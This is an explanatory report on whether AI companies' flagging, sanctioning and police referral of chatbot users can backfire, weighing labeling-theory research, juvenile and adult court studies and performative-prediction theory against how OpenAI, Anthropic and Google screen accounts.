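# Whether flagging AI users as misuse risks provokes misuse

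## How AI users are flagged, and why flags might backfire

Companies that run AI chatbots monitor how people use them, partly to catch anyone planning violence, fraud or a hacking attack. A *flag* is a mark that a company puts on an account because software or a human reviewer judges that its user may be misusing the service. A *sanction* is what the user experiences afterwards: a warning, a restriction, a suspension, a ban, or a report to someone else, such as the police. Both are meant to prevent harm, but criminologists have argued for decades that official punishment sometimes pushes people further into crime, and a person who learns that a chatbot company thinks they look dangerous might react the same way. A flag or sanction *backfires* if it causes the person to do more harm than they would have done without it.

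Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, a page of enforcement figures from the company that makes the Claude models, lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. The total includes accounts that broke the terms of service or came from places Anthropic does not serve, and the company gives no breakdown, so the figure can't be used as a count of dangerous people. Users filed 398,000 appeals in those six months, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. The page does not report what banned users did next, which one would need to know to detect a backfire.

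### From a conversation to a sanction

Software does the first screening. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists its tools in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). They include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "allowed" and "possible violation"), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude. Several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for one type of harm, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Some misuse only shows up across many exchanges, so Anthropic also summarizes individual interactions and analyzes the summaries for signs of misuse across the whole account.

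Trained staff then review what the software flagged. OpenAI acknowledges that automated systems may pick up a worrying signal without capturing what the person meant, so its reviewers read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. A reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation, or pass the case up for further investigation. Under Google's *Abuse monitoring* policy for programmers who build on its Gemini models, only projects that consistently look suspicious may go to a member of staff. Google keeps prompts and outputs for 55 days so it can check them.

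Software can block a reply without a reviewer. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reported OpenAI's announcement that ChatGPT would also be able to end a chat automatically when it shows signs that someone is fixating on violence. After several such endings, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. How often this happens is unknown, since the announcement gave no number of ended chats, pauses or bans, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

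Sanctions range from warnings to bans. A warning tells users that their activity may conflict with the rules but doesn't restrict their access, though OpenAI adds on its help pages that continued violations may lead to restrictions or permanent closure. A suspension cuts off access temporarily, while a ban closes the account. OpenAI may also close a banned person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the choice of sanction depends partly on how serious the violation was and whether the user has broken the rules before. Google first emails programmers who use Gemini, then limits their usage, then suspends them, and closes accounts only as a last resort. The Chinese chatbot Kimi has a similar range of sanctions, and its *Account suspension & appeals* page, like its American counterparts, offers users an appeal.

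A *law enforcement referral* is a company's decision to report a user to police on its own initiative, which OpenAI does when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Constantin puts the number of these referrals at more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026. Separately, US law requires OpenAI to report child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports in six months, all to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such material. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents who have linked their account to a teenager's when it deactivates the teenager's account over violence.

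### Silent flags and disclosed sanctions

Many flags never reach the user. When an Anthropic classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt, the standing text that the model receives along with the user's messages. This changes Claude's answers without the user necessarily knowing why. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a similar system for users who may be at risk of hurting themselves or others. A model writes safety summaries, which are short notes on worrying things in earlier chats, and ChatGPT uses them for a limited time to answer later requests more cautiously. In OpenAI's internal tests, the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, and users can't appeal against notes they don't know about.

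Users usually find out about a warning, suspension or ban, though OpenAI promises only that it "may notify" people with details and reasons. This matters for *labeling theory*, one of the main ideas behind the backfire claim, which holds that being officially treated as deviant can cause further deviance. Sociologists call the result *secondary deviance*, or rule-breaking that results from society's reaction to earlier rule-breaking. It can happen through self-image, since someone told by an authority that they are a danger may come to believe it. A silent flag can't have this effect because the user doesn't know about it.

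A silent flag can change how the company treats the person. According to Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company may temporarily make its filters more sensitive for people who repeatedly violate its policies, then lower the sensitivity after a period with few or no violations. While the stricter filter is running, a prompt that would have passed a month earlier may count as a new violation. This is called *secondary sanctioning*, meaning further punishment that results from watching a labeled person more closely or treating them more harshly, whether or not their behavior changed.

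Some flags are only partly disclosed to users. In June 2026 OpenAI explained on a help page that a series of risky-looking requests about hacking or biology could trigger extra safety checks on everything the account sent to certain models, including requests about other subjects. Further requests of this kind extend the checks. The user sees a delay and a message, which in some versions stated that their conversations had "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". OpenAI adds that such a notice is not by itself a finding that the user broke any rule, though users may not read it that way.

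### Borderline users and determined actors

The backfire claim is mainly about *borderline users*, people flagged for their behavior who have no settled intention to cause harm. Examples might include a man who types out revenge fantasies after losing his job, or a teenager who keeps asking about past shootings. Their intentions could still change, so a company's response could plausibly push them toward or away from harm.

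Organized fraud groups and state propaganda teams have already decided what they want to do. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes a banned ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The account's activity revealed a well-resourced plan for covert influence operations. OpenAI found that such actors rarely keep to one platform and may use different AI models at different stages of their work. For them, a ban is an expected setback. They may learn to hide better, which is a real problem, but they are unlikely to start thinking of themselves as criminals because a company closed their account.

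The same software flags both groups, along with many people who belong to neither. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing a program or from someone preparing to break into it. A *false positive* is a flag on a person who would not have caused the harm the flag is meant to prevent. Sanctions can also affect people who did nothing suspicious. If a business uses OpenAI's cybersecurity models without giving each of its users a separate identifier, the entire organization may temporarily lose access because of suspicious traffic, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*.

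Appeal figures are a poor guide to how common false positives are. A company overturns a ban when it decides the ban was a mistake under its own rules, so bans stand for many people who broke a rule but would never have hurt anyone. Others don't appeal.

### Four responses

A sanctioned user can stop, carry on, evade or escalate.

The company wants a user who gets a warning to stop. *Deterrence* means refraining from an act for fear of its consequences, but a user may also stop because the warning told them about a rule they didn't know, or because a bad week ended. *Focused deterrence*, a strategy against violent crime, tries to make stopping more likely by identifying the people or groups most involved, warning them directly and offering them help. A user may also read the warning, not care, and carry on.

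*Evasion* means continuing on the same service despite the sanction, usually through another account. *Displacement* means moving the behavior to another service or place. Neither necessarily means the sanction has backfired, since the person may do only as much harm as before. The sanction backfires if the person does more harm in the new setting, for example because a model with weaker safeguards gives them more dangerous help.

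Escalation, the most obvious form of backfire, is when a sanction leads a person to do more harm or worse harm. *Reactance* is psychologists' term for the urge to reassert a freedom that one feels has been taken away. It might lead someone to repeat a forbidden request simply because it is forbidden. *Defiance* is increased offending in reaction to a sanction the person considers unfair. False positives could provoke it, since a person who meant no harm has good reason to think a ban unfair.

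A company can't easily tell these responses apart, because a banned account goes inactive whether its owner has given up, moved to a competitor or opened a new account under another name. OpenAI banned the future perpetrator of the Tumbler Ridge attack in Canada in June 2025, without a referral, and discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public, as O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government.

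### Why a good prediction does not settle it

The effect of a sanction on a person is *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, where *Y*₁ is the harm the person does in the six months after the sanction and *Y*₀ is the harm they would have done in the same six months without it. A positive difference means the sanction backfired, and a negative one means it prevented harm. No one can observe both quantities for the same person. Once the company has suspended someone, *Y*₀ is a *counterfactual*, a fact about what would have happened otherwise.

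A flag can predict harm accurately even if acting on it makes harm more likely. Suppose a company suspends 1,000 flagged users and 50 of them go on to do something harmful, compared with 1 in every 1,000 ordinary users. (These numbers are invented, and much too high for real violence.) The flag was an excellent predictor, but the effect of the suspensions depends on how many of the 1,000 would have done harm if the company had left them alone, which its records can't show. If 50 would have, the suspensions made no difference overall. If 80 would have, they prevented 30 cases on balance, and if 30 would have, they caused 20 on balance.

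Worse, a backfire makes the flag look more accurate. In the scenario where the suspensions caused 20 extra cases, the share of flagged users who did harm rose from 3% to 5%. Successful deterrence lowers that share, which makes a good classifier seem to overestimate risk.

Comparing people's behavior before and after a sanction doesn't solve the problem either. Companies tend to flag people at their worst moments, and many would have calmed down anyway, which makes the sanction look more effective than it was. Others were already heading toward something terrible and got worse for reasons unrelated to the company.

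The apparent effect of a ban also depends on what it is compared with. A ban could easily look better than no response but worse than a warning. Averages can also mislead, because a sanction that deters 30 people and provokes 30 others has an average effect of zero.

The most reliable way to estimate the missing quantity is a *randomized trial*, in which chance decides who gets the sanction. With enough people, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so a difference in their later behavior is the average effect of the sanction. A company could send a warning to a random half of the users who commit some minor violation and silently block the reply for the rest. It could not ethically randomize whether to act on a credible threat to kill someone, so trials are most likely where the stakes are lowest.

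A *quasi-experiment* compares similar people who have been divided almost arbitrarily by something other than a researcher. A cutoff can create such a division. OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to its cybersecurity models when suspicious activity passes a set threshold, and accounts just above the threshold are probably much like those just below it. If the accounts just above it behaved worse than those just below after regaining access, that would be some evidence of backfire. But the evidence would apply only to people near the threshold, and only if nothing else changes there. For example, if a reviewer looks at each case before acting, the two groups would be less alike.

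Serious harm is hard to study with either method because it is rare. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 flagged users would commit a violent act. In a trial with 100,000 people in each group, researchers would then expect ten such acts among the users who weren't sanctioned. Even if the sanction doubled that number to twenty, the difference would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Researchers therefore tend to count something more common, such as repeat violations of a platform's rules, although most repeat violators never attack anybody.

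## How an official label can change identity and opportunities

Some studies have compared similar people who did and didn't receive an official label from a court. Among teenagers, the label and its consequences seem to make later offending slightly more common, though the estimate is uncertain. Among adults facing their first criminal record, the effect is large. Much of the effect on adults probably comes from consequences, such as lost jobs, that a private flag on a chatbot account doesn't have.

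### Where the idea comes from

The historian Frank Tannenbaum gave an early version of labeling theory in *Crime and the Community* (1938). He described boys who break windows, climb over roofs and steal from pushcarts. The boys think of this as play, but the neighbors see a nuisance and eventually demand that someone deal with it. Adults first condemn what a boy did and later condemn the boy himself. Teachers, police officers and courts single him out, and he learns from their treatment that he is not like other children. Tannenbaum concluded that "the person becomes the thing he is described as being", a line quoted in *Measuring the Contextual Effects and Mitigating Factors of Labeling Theory* (Restivo and Lanier, 2015).

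The sociologist Edwin Lemert introduced the term secondary deviance in *Social Pathology* (1951) to describe rule-breaking as a way of coping with problems that other people's reactions have created. He contrasted it with primary deviance, the ordinary rule-breaking that people do for many reasons without seeing it as part of who they are. Lemert thought secondary deviance developed through a long exchange rather than from a single punishment. In his account, a person breaks a rule, is punished, breaks it again, meets a harsher response and starts to resent the people responsible. The person settles into the deviant role only after the community has formally stigmatized them.

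Howard Becker, who studied marijuana users and dance musicians, argued in *Outsiders* (1963) that an act becomes deviant only when people with the power to enforce a rule apply that rule to someone. Enforcers make mistakes and miss many violations, so the people they label are not quite the same as the people who broke the rule. Becker called those who are wrongly labeled the "falsely accused", and they roughly correspond to an AI company's false positives. He also thought that a deviant label tends to outweigh whatever else people know about someone, so they see a bookkeeper with a conviction mainly as a criminal.

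Labeling theory was very popular in the 1960s and 1970s, but by 1985 criminologists had dismissed it. Paternoster and Iovanni (1989), in *Labeling Perspective and Delinquency*, argued that the critics had mostly refuted an oversimplified version, in which any label makes anyone worse. In their restatement, a label first causes problems of adjustment, and those problems may then lead to more deviance. Whether this happens depends on who the person is and how others respond. This conditional version is more believable but harder to refute, because a study that finds no effect may have looked at the wrong people. It is only useful if its supporters can specify in advance when they expect a label to do harm.

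A label can be critical for someone at an early stage who may only be experimenting with crime, according to *Labeling and intergenerational transmission of crime*, a study of convictions in families. Borderline AI users are in a similar position.

### Self-image, opportunities and friends

Researchers usually look for three routes from a label to further crime.

A label can change a person's self-image. If an authority calls a boy a delinquent, his parents and teachers may start treating him as one, and he may come to see himself as they do. Breaking rules then feels more in character to him and less like a lapse.

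An official label can also take away opportunities. An employer sees a criminal record and hires someone else, or a school expels a student after an arrest. Crime then becomes more attractive, because the person has lost legal income and no longer has a job or a place at school to lose by offending. This can happen even if the person's opinion of themselves hasn't changed.

Finally, a label can change who a person's friends are. Law-abiding classmates may avoid a boy who has been to court, or he may avoid them because he expects rejection. This can leave him with people who don't mind his record, often because they have one too, and who may teach him new offenses or make old ones seem normal.

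Restivo and Lanier tested all three routes on the same group of young people, which few researchers had done. They used interviews with 677 American children from high-risk neighborhoods, schools and families, at about ages 12, 14 and 15. Nearly a quarter reported an arrest between the first two interviews. Arrested children admitted to more delinquency at 15 than the others, even after accounting for delinquency at 12. The standardized coefficient was 0.19, where 0 would mean no relationship.

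If a route explains part of that relationship, the coefficient should shrink when the analysis accounts for that route. It barely fell, from 0.19 to 0.18, when the analysis accounted only for self-image. It fell to 0.16 with only the children's hopes for school and work, and to 0.12 with only delinquent friends. Accounting for all three brought it to 0.09, about half the original figure. Restivo and Lanier also describe earlier research in Rochester, New York, in which delinquent friends accounted for nearly half of the effect of official intervention.

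Friends therefore look like the main route, at least for young teenagers, but the test favored that route over the others. To measure self-image, the researchers asked children whether they felt useless or had good qualities, not whether they thought of themselves as delinquents, which is what the theory is about. Children's job hopes at 15 are also a poor substitute for data on their actual jobs at 25. And the researchers measured friendships in the same interview as delinquency, so some children may have started offending before they found like-minded friends.

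*Labeling effects of initial juvenile justice system processing decision* (Rowan, Fine and colleagues, 2023) gives clearer evidence about the order of events because it tracked the friendships of 1,172 teenagers for three years after a first offense. The justice system processed 45% of them formally, with a petition and court hearings, and the rest informally, for instance by requiring an apology letter or community service. Formally processed teenagers gained new deviant friends at a 17% higher rate and new law-abiding friends at a 10% lower rate, but were no more likely to lose existing friends. The differences are modest, since the average teenager added fewer than one new deviant friend between interviews. The results also suggest that the label matters mostly when young people meet someone new, perhaps because old friends already know what they are like.

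### Experiments on juvenile court

Neither of these studies assigned the label at random. *Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg, 2010), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, included only experiments that assigned it at random or nearly so, for example by alternating cases. It found 29 such experiments, with 7,304 young people aged 17 or under. About three quarters of the experiments date from before 1990.

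All the participants had come to the attention of the authorities for an offense, mostly a minor one, but no court had yet decided their guilt. One group continued through the juvenile justice system. The other group got *diversion*, meaning officials took them out of the system. In about half of the experiments, the diverted young people received services such as family counseling, and in the rest they simply went home, sometimes after a talking-to.

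The review reports the difference between the groups as Cohen's *d*, which is measured in standard deviations. Zero means processing made no difference to later delinquency, a positive number means processing reduced it, and a negative number means processing increased it.

| Outcome | Experiments | *d* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who offended again, first follow-up | 27 | −0.11 | −0.22 to 0.02 |
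| Share who offended again, longest follow-up | 27 | −0.15 | −0.265 to −0.035 |
| Number of offenses | 7 | −0.23 | −0.41 to −0.06 |
| Severity of offenses | 9 | −0.14 | −0.33 to 0.05 |
| Offenses young people reported themselves | 5 | −0.15 | −0.40 to 0.10 |

In a shorter edition of the review, Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg (2013) translate the −0.11 into roughly 5 to 6 percent more delinquency among processed youths. For example, if 40 of every 100 diverted teenagers offended again, a *d* of −0.11 would mean that about 45 of every 100 processed teenagers did, which is a small effect for one teenager but meaningful for a court that handles thousands.

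The interval gives the range of average effects reasonably compatible with the data. For the first follow-up, it runs from a backfire twice as large as the estimate to a very slight benefit, so the experiments don't rule out that processing makes no difference. The interval for the longest follow-up excludes zero. All five averages suggest backfire, which adds some support, but they aren't independent because they come partly from the same experiments. The evidence against a large deterrent effect is stronger than the evidence for backfire, because the averages would not all be negative if going to court frightened many of these teenagers into behaving.

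The experiments can't isolate how much of this is due to the label, because processing involves more than labeling. A processed teenager may get a finding of guilt, but also several court hearings, a probation officer, a punishment, and time in waiting rooms with other delinquents. Researchers designed most of the experiments to test diversion programs, so they treated ordinary processing as the comparison group and often didn't describe it. Some of the extra arrests may also be due to police watching processed teenagers more closely. Diverted teenagers weren't free of labels either, because they had already encountered the authorities.

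The effect of processing on the share of teenagers who offended again was only −0.04 when compared with simple release, but −0.16 when compared with diversion with services. If the label did most of the damage, sparing a teenager the label should have helped even without any counseling, and it hardly did. The services may account for much of the benefit of diversion. But this comparison is between different experiments in different places, and the results for other outcomes are inconsistent. In the three experiments that counted offenses after simple release, the effect was −0.36, while in the six that measured severity it was 0.02. Some of these figures come from so few experiments that it would be unwise to rely heavily on any one of them.

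Petrosino and colleagues warn that the experiments do not support putting teenagers into diversion programs when officials would have ignored their behavior, because the experiments only included young people whom the system might otherwise have processed. For the same reason, an AI company could not cite them to show that a mild sanction is harmless for users it would previously have left alone.

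### Adults with a first criminal record

An adult's conviction can sometimes be separated from the punishment, because the law may let a judge give two people the same sentence but only one of them a record. Florida judges can sentence someone to probation for a felony, a serious crime, while withholding the formal finding of guilt. The person keeps their civil rights and can lawfully tell an employer that they have no felony conviction. Chiricos, Barrick and colleagues (2007), in *Labeling of Convicted Felons and Its Consequences for Recidivism*, examined 95,919 people who received probation between 2000 and 2002. Judges withheld the label from about 60% of them, according to Florida State University's *When criminal label closes doors, felons more likely to re-offend*. Overall, 19% committed another felony within two years, and people with the label were significantly more likely to do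 so.

An obvious objection is that judges presumably withhold labels from defendants who seem likely to stay out of trouble, and who would have done better anyway. Chiricos and colleagues adjusted for the characteristics in their data, but a judge may also notice remorse, a supportive family or a job offer, which the data may not include. The same objection applies to the studies by Restivo and Lanier and by Rowan and colleagues, even though the latter balanced its groups on 33 characteristics. The objection is serious because when researchers match Americans arrested as teenagers with similar people who weren't arrested, the gap in adult crime shrinks a lot, and on some measures it disappears.

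Better matching can't fully answer the objection, because researchers can match people only on what was recorded. Randomized experiments like those in the Campbell review do answer it, and good quasi-experiments come close. Two more recent studies, both of adults, used quasi-experiments that arose from the ordinary workings of American courts.

In *Diversion in the Criminal Justice System*, Mueller-Smith and Schnepel (2020) studied people facing their first felony charge in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Diversion lets many Texas defendants avoid a conviction if they admit guilt and complete supervision similar to ordinary probation. In 1994, a legal reform abruptly reduced diversion for certain drug and property charges by 24 percentage points. In 2007, voters unexpectedly rejected a plan to expand the jail, and diversion of low-risk defendants immediately rose by 18 points.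 Defendants charged just before and just after each change were much alike but had quite different odds of being convicted.

Since the changes affected only some defendants, the researchers had to scale up the difference they saw:

effect of diversion = change in later convictions at the cutoff ÷ change in the diversion rate at the cutoff

Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the share of defendants with a later conviction rose by 6 points when diversion fell by 24 points. Diversion would then have reduced the chance of another conviction by 6 ÷ 24, or 25 percentage points, for those whose treatment changed. This calculation only works if nothing else affecting these defendants changed on the same date. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel checked this by looking at other felony defendants in the same courts, and at the same dates one year earlier and later, and found no comparable jumps.

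Over ten years, diversion reduced the chance of any new conviction by about 45% and the number of new convictions by about 75%, with similar results in the 1994 and 2007 groups. In the 1994 group, it also raised employment by 18 percentage points, a relative increase of nearly half, and total earnings by about $85,000. The employment and earnings estimates for the 2007 group were also positive but weren't statistically significant. The differences in the 1994 group were still there after 20 years.

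These results come closer to isolating the label's effect than the juvenile experiments do. In 1994, the defendants who missed out on diversion mostly got probation, so both groups lived under similar supervision, and they spent similar amounts of time behind bars for the first five years. Diverted people found work largely in industries less open to people with records, which fits the lost-opportunity route. But diverted defendants may also have behaved better because breaking the terms could lead to a conviction for the original crime. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel don't claim to have ruled this out, but they think the threat played a smaller part, because the effect lasted long after the threat expired (about three years on average) and seemed no weaker for people whose cases the court simply dismissed.

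The label was lighter still in *Misdemeanor Prosecution* (Agan, Doleac and Harvey, 2021), which studied nonviolent minor offenses in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston, between 2004 and 2018. The prosecutor on duty in the courtroom decided whether a case went ahead, and some prosecutors were much more lenient than others. Supervisors assigned prosecutors to courtrooms mainly by availability, so which one a defendant got was largely luck.

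Dropping the case cut the chance of a new criminal complaint within two years by 29 percentage points, or 53%, which implies a fall from about 55% to about 26%. The estimate applies only to borderline defendants, roughly a tenth of the sample, whom some prosecutors would have charged and others would not. The office's records lacked the prosecutor's name in two thirds of cases, but the researchers got similar results when they inferred missing names from other cases in the same court on the same day or in the same week.

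Only 26% of the prosecuted cases ended in a conviction, and few defendants went to prison or jail. But prosecution put the charge itself on a statewide record that employers could request under certain conditions. Avoiding prosecution reduced the chance of a new complaint by 81% for people with no earlier record, but had no clear benefit for people who already had one. The stress of a long court case should have harmed both groups, so Agan and colleagues think the effect comes from getting a first record. They suggest that prosecution takes away a clean record that people would otherwise try to protect. The drop in complaints was also clearest for offenses in which police have little choice about making an arrest, so closer police attention to people who were prosecuted is unlikely to explain all of it.

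The Texas and Massachusetts effects are several times larger than the one in the juvenile experiments. We would expect this difference if lost opportunities caused much of the harm, because employers usually have a harder time seeing juvenile records than adult ones. The comparison is loose, though, because the people and the measures differ.

The findings are less consistent about who the label harms most. In Florida it made the biggest difference for women, white people, and people with no conviction before the age of 30. Florida State University reports that Chiricos attributed this to their having more to lose. In Texas, young black men with a minor offense on their record gained the most from avoiding the label. Rowan and colleagues found no difference by race in its effect on friendships. The studies more consistently show that a first label has a larger effect than a later one.

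### What carries over to an AI account

An AI company's flag on an account lacks most of what makes a criminal record harmful. Employers can't look it up, and friends and neighbors don't hear about it. If the account uses a false name, even the company may not know whom it has labeled.

The lost-opportunities explanation therefore mostly does not apply to flagged AI users. A banned user can still lose saved work, and a freelance programmer who relies on Claude might lose a client. But the programmer would lose the client because the tool is gone, not because of a damaged reputation, and can often replace the tool the same day. An employee who triggers a flag on a company account is more exposed to reputational harm, because if the whole business loses access, a manager will probably want to know who caused it.

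The argument about having something to protect may still apply to AI users in a weaker form. A user who has been warned still has an account to lose, while a user who has been permanently banned has no account left to lose with that company, much as a Boston defendant with a first charge no longer has a clean record to protect. This is a reason to think a ban could lead to worse behavior than a warning. But an account is worth far less to most people than a clean record, and the Massachusetts figures don't show how large the effect would be.

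A label can affect behavior through a person's friendships only if other people know about it. Rowan and colleagues note that formal processing is visible, since a teenager appears in court repeatedly and then lives under supervision that others can see. They compare this to what the sociologist Harold Garfinkel called a degradation ceremony, in which someone speaking for the community publicly separates a person from it. An email about usage policies has little of this public character. A user could create an audience by complaining about a ban in a forum, and might meet people there who share ways around the rules. But that user has chosen to join the forum, while a teenager with a court record may have few alternatives to the friends available.

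Of the ways a label can change someone's life, a changed self-image is the most likely to apply to flagged AI users, because only the user has to know about the flag. Even someone who writes under a false name knows that the message is about them. The effect might be stronger for a person who has been confiding violent thoughts to a chatbot and already wonders whether they are dangerous than for someone testing the limits for fun. Wording could also make a difference. A notice that mentions multiple flags for possible risk comes closer to describing a person than a notice that a particular request broke a rule, which describes an act, and a frightened user might well read it that way.

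But the evidence for this route is thin. It accounted for almost none of the arrest effect in Restivo and Lanier's analysis, though the questions used weren't designed to measure it. A flag also differs from a label like "delinquent" or "felon" because it often expresses a suspicion about what someone might do. *Adolescents' own views on their risk behaviors*, a review and commentary, found no research on whether calling adolescents risk-takers leads them to take more risks, even though adults constantly call them that. The process Lemert described involves a long exchange of offenses and penalties, which is another reason to doubt that one warning would change anyone's identity. Months of refusals, stricter filters and suspensions would be more likely to do so.

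### When police or parents find out

Unlike a private flag, a report to police may connect an anonymous account to a named person, and if officers visit the person's home, family and neighbors may find out. If prosecutors bring a charge, the person may also acquire a record that employers can see. At that point the Texas and Massachusetts findings become directly relevant, and the harm could be serious for someone who was never going to hurt anyone.

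Police officers in the Boston area told Agan and colleagues that they can look up their own department's past complaints from their patrol cars, including complaints that prosecutors dropped. If a referral led to a complaint but no prosecution, the complaint might therefore not appear in the statewide record, but local police could still see it.

These findings are weakest for the people referrals are meant to stop. Agan and colleagues excluded every case with a violent or firearm charge, and the Texas diversion program was usually closed to people accused of aggravated violence. Leniency reduced later offending among shoplifters, trespassers and low-risk felony defendants. The findings don't show that a company should keep quiet about a user who has named a target and bought a gun. The harm from labeling is more relevant to doubtful cases, in which a report is less likely to prevent an attack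 and more likely to give a harmless person a record.

A message to parents creates no public record, so it doesn't affect a teenager's job prospects unless the parents involve a school or the police. But parents' opinions affect a teenager's self-image far more than a software company's do. Some parents who receive an OpenAI alert about a deactivated account will start to treat their child as dangerous. They may also stop the child from seeing friends, including law-abiding ones.

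Other parents will ask what is wrong and find a counselor. Family counseling was among the services in the Campbell experiments, where diversion with services compared more favorably with court processing than simple release did. The effect of telling parents probably depends more on how they respond than on the alert itself.

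## How closer watching can make a prediction look true

Most of the studies of court labels counted new arrests, complaints or convictions. These counts depend on both what people do and how closely someone watches them, so secondary sanctioning can look exactly like backfire in official records. Studies that measured both arrests and behavior suggest that closer attention explains much of the rise in arrests after a teenager's first contact with the justice system, though probably not all of it.

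### Prophecies that come true on paper

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton coined that term for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his invented example, a rumor spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, so depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails. Merton mainly applied the idea to racial discrimination, according to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009).

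In Merton's story, the prophecy causes the bank to fail. Labeling theory makes a similar claim about people. But a prediction can also seem true without affecting what it predicts. Suppose the rumor reached the bank inspectors but not the depositors, and the inspectors began to audit this bank every week and its competitors once a year. They would find more errors there even if its bookkeeping was no worse, and they might take those errors as proof that the rumor was right.

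Computer scientists use the term *performative prediction* for predictions that affect their own outcomes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), who set out the theory in a paper of that name, give the example of a bank that thinks a loan applicant may not repay. The bank charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, and the higher payments make the applicant more likely to default. A later review, *Performative Prediction* (2023), points out that traffic forecasts can have the opposite effect. If drivers hear that a road will be jammed, they avoid it, and the jam may never form.

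The usual theory of machine learning assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the data. Perdomo and colleagues drop that assumption. Let θ stand for the model's settings, *z* for the data on one person (including the recorded outcome), and ℓ for the size of the model's error on that person. Once an organization starts using the model, the data come from a distribution *D*(θ) that depends on the model itself:

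average error = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], where *z* comes from *D*(θ)

Organizations usually respond to changing data by retraining. They take the data that appeared while the current model, θₜ, was in use and choose the settings that would have fitted them best:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], where *z* comes from *D*(θₜ)

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data its own use produces gives back the same model. Its predictions then fit that data, so the people running it see no reason to change it.

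Stability is not evidence that a model does any good. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that it is always possible to predict social events accurately, however strongly the predictions influence them, and showed that such predictions are often undesirable. The 2020 theory also compares models in use only with other models in use. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that the theory leaves out the case in which nobody uses a model, so it can't define the effect of introducing one. That case is the one that matters for backfire, because it corresponds to *Y*₀, the harm a person would have done without the sanction.

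The formulas also treat a change in behavior and a change in record-keeping in the same way. Both simply alter *D*(θ).

### Equal behavior, unequal records

In this invented example, a company has two groups of 1,000 users, and 100 people in each group break a rule in a given month. The company has flagged one group and runs a strict filter on it that catches 90% of the rule-breakers. The ordinary filter it runs on everyone else catches 30%.

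recorded rate = true rate × detection rate

flagged users: 10% × 90% = 9%

other users: 10% × 30% = 3%

The flagged users look three times as dangerous entirely because of the filter. It would be wrong to conclude from these figures that the company had flagged the right people, as a manager might, or that the flag had made them worse, as a critic might.

The error can also perpetuate itself. Suppose the company reviews its policy every month and applies the strict filter to any group with a recorded rate above 5%. The flagged group stays at 9% and keeps the strict filter, while the other group stays at 3% and never gets it. If the company had flagged the other group first, the figures would be reversed and just as stable.

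Closer watching can even hide a drop in misuse. If the flag cut the true rate among flagged users in half, to 5%, their recorded rate would be 4.5%, still higher than everyone else's. Their true rate would have to fall below about 3.3% before they looked safer than the others.

False alarms also raise the recorded violation rate. A more sensitive filter catches more real violations, but it usually also marks more harmless requests as violations. If the strict filter wrongly recorded violations by 5% of the 900 flagged users who had followed the rules, it would add 45 people to the count and raise the recorded rate from 9% to 13.5%.

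Real gaps in detection may be much smaller than the one in this example. AI companies already screen ordinary users' messages with software, whereas police can't watch every street.

The opposite error occurs when flagged users move to accounts that nobody has linked to them. Suppose 80 of the 100 rule-breakers in the flagged group open new accounts and carry on as before. The 20 who stay still face the strict filter, which catches 18 of them, so the flagged group's recorded rate falls from 9% to 1.8%. The flag appears to have prevented four fifths of the violations, but it prevented none.

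The new accounts also distort the comparison group. They look like ordinary new users, so they get the ordinary filter, which catches 24 of the 80. The company now counts 54 violators among 1,080 unflagged accounts, a rate of 5%. The flagged users appear much better behaved than everyone else, even though as many people are breaking the rules as before.

### Arrests and self-reports

One way to check for closer watching is to ask people what they have done and compare their answers with their arrest records. *Recidivism Rates of Diverted Juvenile Offenders* (Lincoln, Teilmann and colleagues, 1977) reported on an early California experiment that did this with 306 young people whom police had arrested. Each was supposed to be assigned at random to one of four outcomes. Police released some outright, referred some to a counseling agency that was paid for its work, referred others to an agency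 without payment, and sent the rest to juvenile court. The criminologist Malcolm Klein, one of the researchers, published a fuller account in 1986.

| | Released | Referred, agency unpaid | Referred, agency paid | Sent to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within 15 months | 37% | 45% | 58% | 62% |
| Average rearrests (interviewed youths) | 0.94 | 1.41 | 2.56 | 1.71 |
| Average offenses they reported (interviewed youths) | 49.8 | 46.9 | 54.6 | 54.0 |

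Lincoln and colleagues concluded that the court group's higher arrest figures, which look like strong evidence of backfire, arose because the authorities were catching more of the same behavior. The gap between court and release was still there after 27 months, when police had rearrested 73% of the court group and 49% of the released group, according to Petrosino and colleagues. Among the young people interviewed, the court group had 82% more rearrests than the released group but reported only 8% more offenses, and none of the differences in reported offenses were statistically significant. Even the paid counseling agencies may have drawn attention to their clients, although they earned an extra $150 for each one who avoided arrest for six months.

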